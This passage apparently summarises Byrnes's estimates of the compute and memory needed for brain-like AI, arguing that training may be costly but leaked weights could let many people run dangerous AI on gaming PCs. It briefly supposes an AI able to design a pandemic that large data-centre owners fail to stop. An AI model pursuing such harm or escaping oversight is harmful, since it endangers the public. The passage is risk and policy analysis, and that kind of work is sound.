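Memory is the weaker part of the estimate. Byrnes first put the brain's stored knowledge at no more than 10 gigabytes, then raised the limit to 100 after a reader mentioned people who had reportedly memorised thousands of books. A gaming graphics card holds less than that, but Byrnes kept the original conclusion. Byrnes's main doubt is that researchers may miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and use far more hardware to make up for it.

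The hardware needed for training is even less certain. A person takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, which at Byrnes's rate is 6 × 10^22 operations, or a fifth of what GPT-3 used. A limit aimed at the largest training runs would not apply to a run that small. But Byrnes also cites an estimate that training an AI could take several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year. At 300 million times, the total would be about 10^30 operations, and only a few companies or governments could attempt it. Even then, Byrnes expects the trained weights to leak eventually, after which many people could run and adapt them.

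Byrnes doubts that the owners of large data centres would protect everyone else from a dangerous AI running on a gaming PC, even though their own systems would be smarter. This is because an AI able to design a pandemic is dangerous however smart other AIs are, and powerful institutions have often failed to act against known risks.

A missing mechanism could still need a lot of hardware, however. The transformer was a new mechanism that made better use of chips, so developers bought far more of them. If the next one is similar, whoever has the most chips when it arrives will gain the most. Limits on computing power could then reduce the resulting jump in capabilities, even if they didn't delay the discovery.
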